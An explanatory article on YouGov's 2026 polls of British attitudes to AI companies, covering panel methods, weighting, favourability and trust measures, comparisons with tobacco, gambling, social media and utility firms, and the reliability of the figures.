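# YouGov's 2026 polling on what Britons think of AI companies

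## What does a poll about "AI companies" measure?

About three in five Britons viewed AI companies negatively in YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, published on 1 October 2026. Tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular.

An AI company, or AI firm, is a business whose main product is AI models or services built on them. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, is one. Pollsters often let respondents decide for themselves what the term means, so interpreting a figure like three in five first requires looking at who answered.

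### YouGov and its panel

YouGov is a commercial research firm that began polling online in Britain in 2000, when few others did, and now works in more than 50 countries. Much of its work is for clients, who decide whether to publish the results, but its own editorial staff also write and publish surveys, according to YouGov's *Methodology*. The firm also offers data to AI brands on how consumers see them, and in November 2026 it was advertising on its UK home page a research product that combines AI simulation with answers from real people.

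The respondents come from an opt-in panel, which any adult can join to take surveys. YouGov recruits members through advertising and partnerships with websites, and its *Reality Report* (2026) lists search engines, social media and affiliate sites among the channels. Specialist partners recruit hard-to-reach groups, such as young people and ethnic minorities, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Consumer Insights Tracker Technical Report*, which covers a government survey that uses the same panel. The agency's report gives the panel over 400,000 active members in the UK. The British version of YouGov's *Methodology* gives a figure of over 1 million British adults, which presumably includes many who signed up but rarely answer.

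Members earn 50 to 100 points for a short survey, according to YouGov's *Our panel*. *Top 22 online survey sites* (Keefe, 2025), a guide for the consumer website MoneySavingExpert, put the typical rate at 50p for five to ten minutes' work. YouGov pays nothing out until a member has 5,000 points, worth £50, which usually took Keefe's readers one to two years. Few people can be taking part for the income alone. YouGov reports that many members want to contribute to research and have their voice heard, and they may differ in this from people who never join.

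### From the panel to a sample

NatCen (2026), the research organisation that runs the British Social Attitudes survey, draws its sample from the Post Office's list of addresses, so people can't volunteer for it. YouGov instead selects respondents from a pool of volunteers, a method it calls active sampling.

YouGov chooses respondents using quotas, which are target numbers for each kind of person. For its weekly voting polls, it sets quotas by age, gender, education, ethnicity, region, occupational class and vote at the last general election, and usually ends up with just over 2,000 respondents. When members accept an invitation, software sends them to whichever survey is most short of people like them at that moment, so AI enthusiasts and opponents cannot seek out the survey about AI.

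The people who finish a survey never match the country exactly, so YouGov weights the results, counting some respondents more and others less until the sample has the right make-up. In its survey of 2,051 adults on 11 and 12 June, YouGov counted the 171 respondents aged 18 to 24 as 215 and the 544 aged 65 and over as 484 (*Survey Results*, 2026). It takes its targets for the sample's make-up from the census, official population estimates, large random surveys and election results, and it caps the weights so that no respondent counts for too much.

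Weighting of this kind often changes the headline figure less than one might expect. In the June survey, 44% of the youngest group had an unfavourable view of social media companies, against 57% of all adults. Raising that group's share of the sample from 8% to 10% lowers the overall figure by only about a third of a percentage point. YouGov acknowledges that weighting cannot correct for traits the pollster leaves out. Weighting also doesn't correct errors caused by a question's wording.

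"Britons" in YouGov's reports usually means adults aged 18 and over in Great Britain, which excludes Northern Ireland. The June tables have columns only for England, Wales and Scotland. The Office for National Statistics also limits its regular survey of public opinion to Great Britain (ONS, 2026). Other surveys cover the whole United Kingdom, including NatCen's since 2024, when it also began to include 16- and 17-year-olds. YouGov polls the whole UK for some clients, as it did with 2,911 adults for Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, a study of attitudes to AI.

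For most purposes, it makes little difference whether a poll covers Great Britain or the whole UK. Northern Ireland has roughly 3% of the UK's population, so even if opinion there differed by 20 points from opinion in Great Britain, including it would move the overall figure by little more than half a point. When two surveys disagree, a difference in age range or question wording is a more likely cause.

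### Daily questions and longer surveys

YouGov's published figures on AI come from two kinds of poll. In one, the firm asks three or four topical questions on most weekdays, using a larger sample than an ordinary survey, and publishes the results quickly. For example, 5,697 adults answered YouGov's *How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about technology companies* (2025) on 13 January 2025, and 4,668 answered YouGov's *Thinking about the development of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 19 February 2026.

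Anyone can answer a daily question on YouGov's website or app and watch the running totals, which may be confused with the final figures. The running totals are unweighted, and people with a particular interest in the topic may be more likely to take part. The final figures include only panel members who answered the question in a regular survey, and YouGov weights their answers to match the adult population.

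A longer survey usually has 1,000 to 2,000 respondents, takes them less than 20 minutes and stays open for one to five days. Because the same people answer many questions, an analyst can compare their answers to different questions. In June YouGov asked people to rate social media companies and then asked how long they spent on social media each day. Of those who spent up to half an hour, 67% had an unfavourable view of the companies, compared with 36% of those who spent more than four hours. A daily question on the companies alone would have shown the average but not this gap.

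### The favourability scale

YouGov usually measures liking by asking about favourability. In June 2026 it asked, "How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about each of the following sectors", and respondents could choose very favourable, somewhat favourable, neither, somewhat unfavourable, very unfavourable or "don't know". They rated whole industries one after another on the same scale.

Pollsters often reduce the answers to one number, net favourability, which is the percentage favourable minus the percentage unfavourable. Suppose 5% of respondents are very favourable to an industry, 15% are somewhat favourable, 30% are somewhat unfavourable and 20% are very unfavourable, while 25% choose "neither" and 5% do not know. Net favourability is then 20 − 50 = −30, on a scale from −100, where everyone is unfavourable, to +100.

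The net score is useful for ranking industries, but it loses information. An industry that 5% like and 35% dislike also scores −30, though most people have no view of it. The score also doesn't show how strongly people feel. In the June survey, utility companies had a worse net score than social media companies (−50 against −44), but the same share of people, 27%, were *very* unfavourable to each. The extra dislike of utilities came entirely from people with milder unfavourable views.

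### Liking, trust, approval and use

A favourability score measures liking, but reports of such polls often shift from liking to other attitudes. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported the October finding as three in five and paired dislike with distrust in the headline. These are different attitudes, and YouGov asks about them separately.

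Trust is the expectation that a company will do a particular thing, such as tell the truth or keep its models under control. A week before the October figures came out, YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) asked whether AI companies could control their models and prevent their use for hacking confidential data. Someone who likes OpenAI could still answer "none" because they believe no company can keep determined hackers out. The question is about ability, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that people think the companies are dishonest.

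YouGov's *As OpenAI reportedly prepares an IPO* gave ChatGPT a net score of +10.7 for general impression among UK consumers who had heard of it, but −36.7 for reputation, which YouGov treats as a measure of trust. Its score for perceived accuracy was −4.5. The same data could therefore be fairly summarised as showing that Britons like ChatGPT or that they distrust it. However, these scores are for a product, and some respondents may have had little idea which company makes it.

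Approval of the technology is a third matter. YouGov's daily question of February 2026 was about the development of AI and did not mention companies. A person can welcome AI in medicine but resent the few firms that own the leading models, or think well of those firms' engineers but want AI development to slow down. The sector wording blurs this distinction somewhat, because YouGov tells respondents to consider an industry's products and services as well as its organisations. A favourability score for AI companies on that wording would partly reflect feelings about chatbots.

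Use is a behaviour, not an opinion, and the number of people who use a company's products is a poor guide to how many like the company. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week, despite worries about privacy and trust. King's College London's *AI and the future of work* found the public more negative than positive about AI overall, with 41% negative, yet more people agreed than disagreed that they would use it in future. Social media offers a precedent. Heavy users are much less hostile to social media companies than light users are, but even among people who spend more than four hours a day on social media, the June survey found 36% unfavourable to the companies and 24% favourable.

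### Which companies do people have in mind?

A British respondent in autumn 2026 probably thinks first of OpenAI, or at least of ChatGPT. Between March and July, 92.7% of the AI users in YouGov's *UK AI brand rankings report 2026* (2026) had heard of ChatGPT, while 36.6% had heard of Anthropic's Claude. Both figures are presumably lower among people who do not use AI. When YouGov asked users which tool they preferred, 30.0% named ChatGPT, 12.7% Amazon's Alexa, 11.6% Microsoft's Copilot, 11.3% Google's Gemini and 4.3% Claude. Apple's Siri, Elon Musk's Grok and Meta AI, from the owner of Facebook, ranked lower in the top ten.

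Several of these owners are hard to classify. Google, Microsoft and Meta all build AI models, but they grew large on search, office software and social networks, and many people will think of them only as tech companies. Others will count them as AI companies because they encounter AI in a search page or a word processor. Which companies respondents have in mind could make a real difference to their answers. In YouGov's November 2026 ratings, Microsoft was popular with 61% of the public and Musk with 20%, so a respondent who thinks of Microsoft's Copilot probably starts with a much more favourable view than one who thinks of Musk's Grok.

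GlobeScan's *Why AI Companies Face Uneven Societal Trust across Markets*, which compares how the public in different countries rates various industries, offers some evidence that the label itself matters. In the UK, "technology and computer companies" ranked near the top of all sectors for their reputation in society, and "AI companies" ranked lower, although a firm like Google plausibly belongs in both groups. The rankings alone don't show whether respondents were thinking of different firms or had the same firms in mind and liked them less as makers of AI.

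In January 2025 YouGov asked about "technology companies that create artificial intelligence (AI) models", which clearly includes Google, Microsoft and Meta. But in September 2026 it asked about "artificial intelligence (AI) companies" and left respondents to decide whether those three counted.

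## How unpopular are AI firms compared with tobacco, gambling and other industries?

AI firms are unpopular in Britain, but much less so than tobacco and gambling firms. YouGov described tobacco and gambling firms as "far more unpopular", and a day later Hale reported for the technology website TechRadar that "three in five" Britons had an unfavourable view of AI firms. Both descriptions are approximate, and they don't show how many people like AI firms or have no view of them, or how large the gap to tobacco and gambling is. The calculations below use 60% as the unfavourable share for AI firms, which could easily be two or three points out.

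TechRadar's headline mentioned no other industry, whereas YouGov's summary put the comparison with tobacco and gambling in the same sentence as the bad news about AI firms. People who saw only the headline might conclude that AI firms are close to being pariahs, while those who saw only the summary might think of them as one more industry that people complain about but keep using. Judging which impression is more accurate requires scores for other industries.

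### Social media, utilities and tobacco in June 2026

YouGov's June 2026 survey of 2,051 adults provides three such scores, though it did not cover AI or gambling firms. The answers below are rounded percentages, so not every column adds up to 100.

| | Social media companies | Utility companies | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very favourable | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Somewhat favourable | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Neither | 28 | 25 | 15 |
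| Somewhat unfavourable | 30 | 35 | 14 |
| Very unfavourable | 27 | 27 | 63 |
| Don't know | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total favourable** | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| **Total unfavourable** | 57 | 62 | 77 |
| **Net favourability** | −44 | −50 | −73 |

If about 60% of Britons are unfavourable to AI firms, that share is between those for social media companies and utilities, and some 17 points lower than tobacco's. The gap with tobacco fits YouGov's phrase "far more unpopular".

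The favourable share for AI firms is missing, but their net score on the June scale could not be as low as tobacco's −73. With 60% unfavourable, it would be −60 even if nobody were favourable. If 13% were favourable, as for social media companies, it would be −47.

People also dislike tobacco more strongly than the other two industries. In June, 63% of respondents had a very unfavourable view of tobacco, compared with 27% each for social media companies and utilities. More people had a *very* unfavourable view of tobacco than had any unfavourable view of utilities. About four in five of those who disliked tobacco chose the strongest answer, compared with fewer than half for each of the other industries.

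Scoring the five answers from +2 for "very favourable" to −2 for "very unfavourable" captures both the direction and strength of opinion. Leaving out people who didn't know, social media companies average about −0.7, utilities −0.8 and tobacco −1.4. A score of −1 means "somewhat unfavourable", so average opinion is slightly less negative than that for the first two industries and much more negative for tobacco.

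How strongly people disapprove of AI firms matters more than a more precise total, because "three in five" could mean that most people mildly disapprove or that many are committed opponents.

### The case for calling AI firms pariahs

In 2022, an unfavourable share of about 60% was enough to put an industry alongside tobacco. That July, when energy prices were climbing steeply, 63% of Britons had an unfavourable view of utility companies, compared with 66% for tobacco companies and 62% for gambling firms, according to YouGov's *Six in ten Britons now have an unfavourable view of utility companies*. These were the three most disliked of the 25 industries YouGov tracked. Glenday (2022) reported the result for the marketing magazine The Drum in *Brits now dislike energy firms as much as tobacco and gambling brands* and warned that utility firms risked becoming "public pariahs".

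By that standard, AI firms look very unpopular. Their 60% would have put them within a couple of points of gambling firms, and probably among the four or five most disliked industries on YouGov's list. The three most disliked were utilities, gambling and tobacco, at 62% to 66%.

But tobacco has since become more unpopular relative to utilities. Between July 2022 and June 2026, the unfavourable share for tobacco rose from 66% to 77%, while the share for utilities barely changed, from 63% to 62%. Chance is unlikely to explain an 11-point rise between two samples of about 2,000 people. A change of wording is also unlikely to explain it, because YouGov's utilities tracker, *How Brits feel about utility companies*, uses the same question as the June survey.

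Gambling firms' unfavourable share has probably risen too. If it were still 62%, YouGov could hardly have described them as far more unpopular than AI firms, at about 60%. A share in the seventies would fit that description better, though this is an inference from YouGov's wording. If it is right, an industry at 60% in 2026 is no longer next to tobacco and gambling, but it may still be near the bottom of the remaining industries, as utilities were in 2022. AI firms are level with social media companies and utilities, but these are only two of the industries YouGov has tracked, and both are notably unpopular.

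Distrust ratings better support the pariah reading. In *AI Trust Report 2026*, Laughlin (2026) analysed data from the polling company Morning Consult, which surveys consumers daily in many countries. After an adjustment for how well known each category is, AI was the 10th most distrusted of 198 categories. Of the more than 3,000 brands that Morning Consult tracks, 60% of AI brands were in the most distrusted quarter, compared with about 25% for a typical industry.

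This ranking is worse than YouGov's comparison would suggest, but the two are compatible. Laughlin's categories are much narrower than YouGov's industries, and the ranking is not direct evidence about Britain. It also measures distrust rather than dislike. A new industry has had less time to earn trust than banks or supermarkets, so it might rank badly for distrust even if few people actively dislike it.

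### The case for an ordinary unpopular industry

The other reading is that AI firms belong with utilities and social media companies, which people criticise but continue to use. The June survey gives more detail on how people view one such industry, because YouGov also asked the same respondents about social media.

Only 9% said that they did not use social media. YouGov found that 28% thought social media was fundamentally harmful however people used it, while 64% thought it was not if people used it properly and in moderation. Among users, 27% said it had a positive effect on them, 27% said it had a negative effect and 40% said neither. So 57% of the public are against social media companies, although most people accept the product and few think it has done them much harm.

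The public's dislike can still harm the companies. In the same survey, 43% said the drawbacks of the invention of social media had outweighed the benefits, compared with 22% who said the opposite, and 79% supported banning under-16s from having accounts. Most people will evidently support a strict rule against an industry even if its score is not as bad as tobacco's. If AI firms are in a similar position to social media companies, the public may be willing to restrict them too.

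Utilities are an even clearer case of people depending on companies they dislike. In a 2022 discussion of companies' environmental and social claims, Glenday reported that only 9% of the public trusted the energy supplier E.On to "do the right thing". The figure was 3% for EDF and for SSE, and 2% for Centrica, which owns British Gas. Households kept buying gas and electricity from these companies because they had little choice.

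People can also dislike an industry without disliking every firm in it equally. In August 2022, British Gas had a score of −9.3 on YouGov's index of brands, down from zero at the start of the year. The utility sector's net favourability in July was −53. The two measures work differently, so the 44-point gap is not an exact comparison. Similarly, ChatGPT has a mildly positive score for general impression, although a majority of Britons have negative opinions of AI companies. People may judge a familiar brand partly by their own dealings with it and an industry by what they have heard in the news.

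AI firms are less like utilities and social media companies in how much people rely on them. YouGov found in October 2026 that about half of Britons use AI every week, whereas nearly everyone needs water and electricity, and nine in ten use social media at least a little. Many weekly AI users could presumably stop without much trouble. The other half of the public has less experience of AI to weigh against its worries about the companies. AI firms seem to be about as unpopular as utilities, even though people could do without them much more easily.

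Tobacco stands out in the June figures because 63% of the public chose the most negative answer and only 4% chose a positive one. A pariah industry, by this standard, is one that a majority strongly dislike and almost nobody likes. About 60% of the public view AI firms unfavourably, so a majority could strongly dislike them only if nearly all of these critics did. That would be very unusual, since even for tobacco about a fifth of critics chose the milder answer.

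### An American survey with AI on the list

The British evidence comes from different surveys, which leaves some doubt about where AI ranks. In the United States, the same people rated AI, social media, utilities, tobacco and gambling in YouGov's *Industry Evaluations* (2024). From 10 to 13 December 2024, YouGov asked American adults how far they agreed or disagreed with a positive statement about each of 23 industries.

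Tobacco (15% agreed, 77% disagreed, net −62) and gambling (15% agreed, 75% disagreed, net −60) came last by a wide margin. No other industry scored below −29. AI's net score was −12, the same as finance's, with 37% agreeing and 49% disagreeing. Seven industries besides tobacco and gambling did worse than AI: social media (−22), oil and gas (−15), pharmaceuticals, advertising, news media, health insurance and, by a single point, real estate.

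The strength of feeling followed a similar pattern. 58% of Americans strongly disagreed with the statement about tobacco and 51% with the one about gambling, compared with 30% for social media and 27% for AI. AI had a sizeable group of strong critics, but nothing like the near-consensus against tobacco. It also had one of the highest shares of people who were not sure, at 15%, compared with 8% for social media.

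This survey is a useful check on the broad ranking of industries in the British result, but not on their scores. It is nearly two years older than YouGov's October comparison, and it measured agreement with a statement about each industry rather than favourability. Views of an industry can also differ between countries. Utilities scored +3 in the American survey, but in Britain they are less popular than social media companies. Still, both surveys put tobacco and gambling far below AI despite using different questions in different countries, which makes it less likely that the British gap is a quirk of one questionnaire.

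### Comparing scores from different surveys

YouGov itself compared AI firms with tobacco and gambling firms in a single article. The comparison with social media companies and utilities is weaker because it uses an October figure for AI firms and June figures for the others.

The wording of the June question may have affected the answers. It asked about sectors in the UK, but the best-known AI companies are American, and respondents may have thought more of those companies' bosses in California than of anything happening in Britain. It also told people to consider products and services, and a question without that instruction might draw less favourable answers. The label "AI companies" could matter too, since GlobeScan found that the broader technology industry has a much better reputation in the UK than AI companies do. YouGov's January 2025 question about technology companies that create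 AI models does not help here, because it asked only about those companies.

Ratings of AI firms may also shift a little depending on which industries respondents rated before them. Someone who has just rated tobacco may rate the next industry less harshly because it seems mild by comparison. In 2022 YouGov was tracking 25 industries, including some that people presumably liked, while its June 2026 results cover three unpopular ones.

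These problems matter most where the gaps are small. AI firms, at about 60%, are only about three points above social media companies and two points below utilities. Rounding alone could reverse that order, and a five-point effect from question wording certainly could. The figures therefore can't show whether Britons dislike AI firms more than social media companies or utilities. Differences between the surveys are much less likely to explain the whole gap of about 17 points between AI firms and tobacco.

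Timing is a more serious concern, because an industry's standing can change quickly. Walker's 2022 New Statesman article, *How utility companies have become public enemy number one*, reported that 9% of Britons were very unfavourable to utility companies at the end of 2020, 21% a year later and 49% by August 2022. Meanwhile, the share who were neither happy nor unhappy with them fell from 40% to 14%. People who had thought little about their energy supplier began to dislike it when their bills rose.

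YouGov's article put the very unfavourable share at 39% in early April 2022 and 33% in late July, so either the last part of the rise Walker described happened within a few weeks or Walker used a different data series. On both accounts, millions of people went from indifference to strong dislike in less than two years. By June 2026 the very unfavourable share had fallen back to 27%, but the total unfavourable share was still 62%. Much of the strong dislike had become milder, and few of those people had gone back to having no opinion.

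## What do Britons not trust AI companies to do?

To say that Britons distrust AI companies means little without saying what they doubt the companies will do.

Three expectations matter most for AI firms: that they can control their models (competence), that they tell the truth about what the models do and what could go wrong (honesty), and that they act in the public interest even when it costs them money (motive). A person could think that OpenAI's engineers are competent and its managers are frank about risks, yet still expect the firm to put its investors first.

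British pollsters have asked more about companies' motives than about their competence or honesty, though usually about large technology companies rather than AI companies in particular. YouGov asked about competence in September 2026. Hardly any British polling covers honesty.

### Where the October headlines got "trust"

Hale's headline about dislike and distrust cited YouGov "polls", in the plural. YouGov's comparison of industries does not mention trust in its title or summary, so the claim about distrust probably comes from a daily question of 25 September.

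YouGov asked British adults in a single question how much confidence, if any, they had in AI companies "to be able to control their models" and "prevent them from being used ...". YouGov numbered the question second in a set, so there was probably at least one other question, though not necessarily about AI. Hale's headline implies that most of the answers were negative but gives no figure.

The worries about trust that YouGov reported later in October were about AI itself, so they are a separate finding.

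### Can the companies control their models?

The September question covers two ways of losing control. A model might break into a database without being told to, or a criminal might get it to help with a break-in. Someone who trusts the engineers to prevent the first but not the second has to give one answer for both.

The question also doesn't compare AI companies with other organisations. Hackers regularly steal data from banks, shops and public bodies, so some people may doubt that any organisation can stop them. Asking the same respondents about banks or email providers would show whether AI companies stand out.

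In a separate YouGov project, an AI interviewer asked more than 1,200 UK adults to imagine speaking to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies and to describe their concerns in their own words. People found AI useful for everyday work, but they worried about trust, control and misuse. The respondents don't represent the country, because they had chosen to chat with an AI interviewer. They are presumably more at ease with AI than most people, which suggests that worries about control extend beyond those who avoid the technology.

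Other surveys ask about looking after data, which takes both ability and willingness. *UK embraces AI at scale* (2026), by the accounting and consulting firm EY, found low trust in both companies and governments to manage AI data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a question from the pollster Ipsos, which asks people in many countries whether they trust "companies that use artificial intelligence" to protect their personal data. That wording covers any supermarket or insurer with a chatbot on its website, so a low score would be a problem for AI firms' customers as much as for the firms themselves.

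### Trust in the technology

YouGov's fullest survey of trust, from December 2025, was about AI and its uses, not its makers. YouGov put general questions to 1,287 UK adults on 4 December and questions about AI taking action to 1,187 on 8 December. The main results, in percentages, were:

| Use of AI | Trust | Distrust | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving information or recommendations | 28 | 42 | −14 |
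| Making decisions or taking actions | 14 | 60 | −46 |
| In the technology sector | 28 | 38 | −10 |
| In health | 18 | 48 | −30 |
| In financial services | 15 | 53 | −38 |

YouGov found that 14% of Britons trusted AI to make decisions or take actions (1% a lot and 13% somewhat), though its list of key findings gives 18%. Even at 18%, more than three times as many people distrusted AI in this role as trusted it. Similarly, only 14% of respondents to EY's survey were comfortable with fully autonomous AI.

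YouGov also asked what people would never trust AI to do. The most common answer, at 72%, was acting on their behalf without approval for each action. Between 62% and 66% ruled out political decisions, financial decisions, handling sensitive personal data, and driving a vehicle without human oversight. Fewer ruled out travel decisions (42%) or officiating in professional sport (38%), and 8% didn't rule out any task.

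None of this shows what people think of OpenAI or Google, since a person may refuse to let any software move their money, however careful its maker. The figure for the technology sector is the closest measure of opinion about the makers, and it was the least negative of all the sectors YouGov covered. If people distrusted AI mainly because they distrusted the firms that build it, they would probably be more wary of AI used by those firms than of AI used by a hospital. However, the stakes also differ between sectors, since a bad film recommendation matters less than a bad diagnosis.

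The same survey found that 75% of respondents were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. This result bears more directly on competence, because people who expect AI companies to keep full control of their models have less reason to worry. But some of the 75% may have been thinking of hostile governments or terrorists, and others may believe that nobody could control a sufficiently capable system.

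### Do they tell the truth about the risks?

Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025* (2025) measures whether people trust members of various professions to tell the truth, but it does not cover AI or technology executives. Ipsos telephoned 1,022 British adults aged 16 and over between 5 and 11 November 2025 and asked about 28 groups, from nurses to social media influencers.

Engineers and business leaders are the two groups on the list that most resemble the people at an AI company. Engineers came second, with 90% of the public trusting them to tell the truth, but business leaders came 22nd, below bankers, landlords and estate agents. When an AI company describes the dangers of its own model, the public's reaction may depend on whether a researcher or a chief executive is speaking. It may also depend on what people think an engineer is, since many will picture a civil engineer.

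YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) asked the US public about AI executives on 13 November. Even a British version would only partly fill the gap, because "trustworthy, in general" could mean that the leaders tell the truth, know what they are doing or mean well. A better test of honesty would be to ask whether people expect an AI company to tell the public about a serious fault in a model already on sale.

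According to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), 85% of Britons agree that products and services should have to disclose their use of AI, compared with an average of 80% across 32 countries. People can want this openness without thinking companies are lying, just as shoppers can want ingredients listed on food without suspecting every manufacturer of fraud.

For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 about large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Between 63% and 70% at least somewhat trusted chatbots to give accurate information on public services, elections, climate change, health and legal matters, compared with 38% for advice on personal relationships. Respondents trusted chatbots more than social media and traditional news sources, but less than experts, online search, or friends and family on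 most topics.

These figures are more than double the 28% in YouGov's survey of the same month who trusted AI to provide information, but the questions differed. YouGov asked about AI in general and offered a neutral answer, which 26% chose, whereas Enock and Margetts asked about chatbots on named topics. They also recruited their respondents through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. About 59% of these respondents had a degree and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good, so they were probably more willing than most people to rely on a chatbot.

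Even the higher figures are weak evidence of the companies' honesty. OpenAI has no obvious reason to have ChatGPT mislead people about how to register to vote, but it does have a commercial reason to play down the chatbot's faults. Someone could therefore sensibly trust ChatGPT on elections while doubting OpenAI on safety.

### Do they act in the public interest?

The clearest British evidence on trust in companies' motives comes from a late 2025 survey of 1,928 UK adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society. The institute's article *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reported that 51% did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest.

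*Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025), a repost of the institute's press release, reports that 44% did trust the companies. Since 51% did not, about 5% had no view, so opinion was divided but leaned towards distrust. The repost also reports that 69% did not trust social media companies, but that figure is less reliable than the 51% because it appears in a paragraph the reposter added to the release.

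It is also unclear what the 51% covers. Parker gives the wording as large technology companies, "including social media companies". If respondents saw that phrase, some were reacting to Facebook or TikTok, and large tech firms that don't run social networks would presumably do somewhat better than the figure suggests.

Neither figure is for AI companies, and respondents may not have thought of OpenAI or Anthropic. GlobeScan ranked AI companies well below technology companies for their reputation in society, and AI companies are about level with social media companies on favourability. No pollster has asked whether the public would trust AI companies to act in the public interest, but a plausible guess is that between 51% and 69% would not.

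Diffusion asked UK adults in December 2025 who would gain from AI. Billionaires and corporations were the answer for 68%, while 10% said ordinary people and 22% were not sure. Diffusion quotes Niamh, a freelance writer in Edinburgh, who named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and expected the returns to reach at most twenty thousand people worldwide.

This is a belief about who ends up with the money, not necessarily about the companies' motives. A respondent might think that AI companies mean well but that markets and tax rules will send the profits to shareholders. Still, someone who expects to get nothing from AI has little reason to believe a company that says its work benefits everyone.

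Some distrust of motives may have nothing to do with AI. The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, an earlier tracking survey, found falling trust in utility companies and their use of data, and linked it to wider events such as the energy crisis and the mismanagement of sewage. People had apparently come to think worse of water companies in general, without learning anything new about how they handle data. Similarly, a row over social media or tax could lower trust in a technology firm's AI work.

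### Do people trust the government more?

The Ada Lovelace Institute's survey found more distrust of the government (59%) than of large technology companies (51%), according to *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies*. Diffusion found that 80% did not trust the government to manage AI. Horton (2025) reported in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* that 40% of more than 2,000 adults surveyed for the innovation charity Nesta trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly.

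People were more comfortable with the government using data than with businesses doing so in a 2025/2026 survey by DSIT, the government's science and technology department. Asked about organisations using data to uncover patterns, 75% were comfortable with the public sector doing this, 72% with the government and only 54% with businesses. The government's 18-point lead over businesses contrasts with the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, where it trails large technology companies by eight points.

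Both results can be right because they concern different tasks. Finding patterns in data sounds like routine work, such as planning hospital beds. Acting in the public interest is a test of politicians' motives, and Britons have a very low opinion of politicians. In the Veracity Index, Ipsos found that 14% trusted government ministers to tell the truth. Civil servants ranked 13th of the 28 groups and ministers 26th, so answers about "the government" may depend heavily on which group people picture.

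In Nesta's survey, 38% backed the use of AI in the NHS, compared with 28% each for policing and defence, according to the business website TechRound.

Distrust of the government also comes partly from distrust of the companies' influence over it. Parker reported that 84% were concerned about the government putting the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when it regulates AI. These people may rate the government badly because they think it is too close to the companies, so they are unlikely to want to leave AI to the companies instead. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of American and British polls, concluded that people trust neither the government nor the companies to regulate AI effectively on their own.

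This helps explain why 85% of respondents in Diffusion's survey wanted stronger government action on AI, even though 80% did not trust the government to manage it.

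## How reliable are these figures?

Chance alone could move YouGov's 60% by about two points either way. Errors caused by who takes part and how the question is worded are harder to calculate, and some could be larger.

### Chance

The margin of error is the range within which chance in sampling is likely to have moved a percentage. For a random sample, the usual formula is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share of people giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. Multiplying it by 1.96 makes the range wide enough to cover 95% of samples.

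Many of YouGov's longer surveys have about 2,000 respondents. For a result of 60%, that gives a margin of error of about two points at the 95% confidence level, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 62%. Many daily questions have 5,000 respondents, but the margin is still 1.4 points, because halving it takes four times as many people. For a change between two polls of 2,000, the margin is about three points, because chance affects both polls.

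Weighting widens these ranges. If a pollster counts one person as two, the sample contains no more opinions than before, and the result depends more on who happened to be sampled. A standard approximation replaces n with an "effective" sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights.

In the June survey by YouGov (2026), the age weights alone would reduce 2,051 respondents to an effective sample of 2,007, which makes almost no difference. Verian, a research company that works mostly for governments, academics and charities, used heavier weights in its poll on AI. Only 27% of its respondents had not voted in the 2024 general election, and Verian weighted them up to 46% (*Polling Methodological Note*, 2026), so each non-voter counted as about 1.7 people and each voter as about 0.7. That step alone shrinks the sample from 1,427 to an effective 1,200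 or so and raises the margin of error on a 60% result from 2.5 points to 2.8.

YouGov gives a rough margin of four points for 1,000 respondents, where the formula gives three, presumably to allow for weighting.

Figures for small groups are much less certain. Among the 171 respondents aged 18 to 24 in YouGov's June survey, a figure of 60% would have a margin of error of about seven points, even before accounting for weighting. YouGov warns readers in its tables not to use percentages from groups of fewer than 100.

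### Who joins an online panel?

The formula assumes a random sample, but YouGov's respondents come from a pool of volunteers. People who sign up for online surveys are probably comfortable online and not too anxious about sharing personal details. If they also like technology firms more than average, the poll will overstate AI companies' popularity. Weighting by age, education and past vote would not correct this, because a keen user of new technology and someone who avoids it can share all three traits.

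The bias could also run the other way. People who rarely go online may have no opinion of AI companies, and a poll that misses them will overstate the share with a negative view.

YouGov has had a similar selection problem before. When it reviewed its 2015 general election polls, it found that a decision meant to make its samples less volatile had excluded some panellists with less interest in politics. The samples also had too few women, too many people who had voted Labour in 2010, and inadequate regional weighting. Correcting any one of these last three faults would have moved the result by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, and correcting all three by less than one point. Interest in a subject is harder to correct for than age or sex, because the census does not measure it.

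YouGov replies that every method has biases. It notes that telephone polls typically get a response from fewer than 10% of the people they try to reach. It also cites academic research finding that people with and without internet access now have mostly indistinguishable views. According to *How we ensure our samples reflect the real world*, YouGov compares its panel with the census and recruits to fill the gaps. The firm cites its election record as evidence that this method works, and counts itself among the most accurate pollsters at the 2024 election.

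That record is good evidence that the panel can represent voters, but weaker evidence that it can represent attitudes to AI companies. Pollsters can weight a voting poll by how people voted last time and then check it against the election result, while no election or census shows how many people dislike OpenAI.

Churchgoing is another subject without an official count, and YouGov's panel got it wrong. In 2024 YouGov told the Bible Society, a Christian charity, that 12% of people attended church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* compared this with the British Social Attitudes survey, which uses random samples and in which the share of churchgoing Christians fell from 12% to 9% over the same period. NatCen's *No revival in sight* (2026) reports that the 2025 survey found no revival either.

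YouGov admitted in *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* that fraudulent respondents had shifted the key result by "a few points". The company had not properly applied some of its anti-fraud measures, and the study relied heavily on young people from ethnic minorities, whom fraudsters like to imitate because they get more survey invitations. YouGov reports that fewer than 1% of its UK panellists now fail its checks.

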